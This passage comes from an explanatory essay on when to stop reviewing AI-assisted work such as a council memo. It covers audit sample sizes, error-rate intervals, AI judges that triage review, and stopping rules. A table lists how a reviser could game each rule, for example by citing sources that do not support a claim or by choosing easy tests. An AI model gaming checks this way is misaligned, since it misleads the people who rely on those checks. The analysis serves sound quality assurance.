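| Memos audited, none wrong | 95% confidence interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
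| 20 | 0 to 13.9% |
| 100 | 0 to 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 to 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 to 0.1% |

The interval applies to the whole collection of approved memos and can't show whether a particular memo is right. It also assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance and that the errors are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that shared authorship can break this independence, and that an audit that stops depending on its results needs a different method. If one officer wrote 30 of the 100 memos and believed the same wrong population figure throughout, the sample contains less information than 100 independent memos would.

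Clean samples are much better at ruling out common errors than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 tests of an AI model without a failure are about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. They are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they barely help to distinguish those two rates. An especially harmful kind of error needs its own limit and a sample large enough to test it, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes for financial documents.

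Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only half of the wrong memos, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%. Audit results also go out of date when the AI model, the reviewers or the topics change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore subtracts an allowance for change from the permitted error rate. With a limit of 1%, a clean sample needs 299 items if nothing has changed, but 498 if the error rate may have risen by 0.4 percentage points since the audit.

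American hospitals show how much an audit can add to ordinary reporting. *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of harm, such as a fall, and physicians reviewed the cases the nurses flagged. A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, some of it unavoidable.

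The inspector general later asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the systems had missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. A manager who relied on incident reports would have underestimated the problem by about half. The audit could have missed harm too, since it relied on what hospital staff had written in the records.

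An audit can also measure how often a person and an AI system make the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes recording a doctor's diagnosis before the doctor sees the AI's answer, then comparing both with a reference diagnosis. But showing that shared errors are rare takes many cases. In the paper's example, a pair with fully independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

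Random audits are expensive because most of the items turn out to be fine. An AI judge can direct people to the suspicious ones, which removes more errors for the same effort. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items nobody reviews. If the original rate is e, people review a share b of the items, and those items contain a share R of all the errors, the remaining rate is

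e × (1 − R)/(1 − b).

Suppose 10% of memos are wrong and people review the most suspicious 20%, which contain 60% of the wrong ones. The error rate among the rest is then 10% × 0.4/0.8, or 5%. The city can't estimate R, the 60% in this example, from the suspicious memos alone, because it also needs to know how many errors the judge overlooked. It would still need to audit some memos that the judge considered safe.

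*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its method uses cheap AI scores, has people verify selected items, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the error rate is low or high. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. When nobody knows how often the AI judge is wrong, the method first needs a sample that both people and the AI have checked.

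### Other ways to end the loop

Planting errors and running audits mostly improve the next revision loop, while a better stopping rule can help catch errors in the current draft. The table compares four alternatives to stopping when the reviewer is satisfied.

| Stop when | Errors it reaches | Cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim on a list has evidence | Invented sources and wrong figures | Time for every claim | Cite real sources that don't support the claim, or leave weak claims off the list |
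| A fresh reviewer has no objections | Chance misses, and errors the first reviewer's beliefs or habits hid | Another person's time | Choose a hurried or friendly reviewer |
| The draft has passed a minimum number of targeted tests | Faults that someone thought to test for | Skill in choosing the tests | Choose easy tests, or many versions of the same one |
| The estimated remaining harm is low enough | Potentially any kind, starting with the most serious | Data on how often each kind of error occurs and what it costs | Use optimistic estimates |

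No experiment seems to compare these rules directly, but the memo shows why any one of them is unlikely to be enough. A list of claims and evidence would expose the invented evaluation and the figure of 40,000, since the officer's memory isn't a source. It might not expose the flaw in the argument about the six cities, because the individual facts are right. A targeted test, such as searching for cities that ended free youth fares, could reveal that flaw. Neither check would add the missing yearly cost, but a fresh reviewer from the finance department would probably ask for it.

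Someone has to read each source, because a reviser can satisfy a rule that only requires one by attaching any document on the right topic. A fresh reviewer should see the draft before hearing what the first reviewer thought of it. Tests should come from a list of ways the draft could be wrong, preferably written before anybody knows which tests the draft passes. If the reviser writes both the draft and the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both.

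A rule based on harm compares the time a check takes with the damage it is likely to prevent. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checks a short financial brief. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it's worth doing only when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in the test, a Claude model given the true rate, checked more as the rate rose, but not in the pattern the theory predicted.

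The same calculation can apply to one claim. If there is a 10% chance that the number of under-18s is wrong, and a wrong number would waste ten hours of the council's time, a three-minute lookup saves an hour on average. But an officer who is sure of the 40,000 figure would put that chance near zero and skip the lookup. A better estimate is the share of figures in earlier memos that an audit found to be wrong, because it doesn't depend on how sure the officer feels.

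A memo can still be risky to rely on when no further check is worth doing. In that case, the officer should tell the council which claims nobody has verified.

### When approval is enough

These methods would be excessive for most everyday work. Someone who asks an AI system for a birthday poem can stop when they like it. If the poem is only for their own amusement, an error they never notice does no harm. If it is for a friend, they may still want to check facts such as the friend's age.

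Stopping at approval is also reasonable when the stakes are low. A clumsy sentence in an internal announcement isn't worth a second reviewer's time. But small harms can add up when a company approves the same kind of work thousands of times, and an occasional random audit then adds little work per item.

For more important work, it helps if failures are both visible and easy to reverse. If a new booking page shows the wrong opening hours, a customer will probably notice and the owner can correct them in a minute. Easy reversal is little use if nobody discovers the problem, as when a program slowly corrupts records while the last good backup expires. Seeing the failure is also little help if the damage is immediate, as when a payment goes to the wrong person.

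A reviewer can apply different standards to different parts of a draft. The officer's satisfaction is a reasonable standard for the memo's tone and paragraph order, because a poor choice there does little harm and the councillors can see it for themselves. It is a poor standard for the population figure, the evaluation and the argument about the six cities, because the council could fund a scheme based on those claims and never learn that they were wrong.
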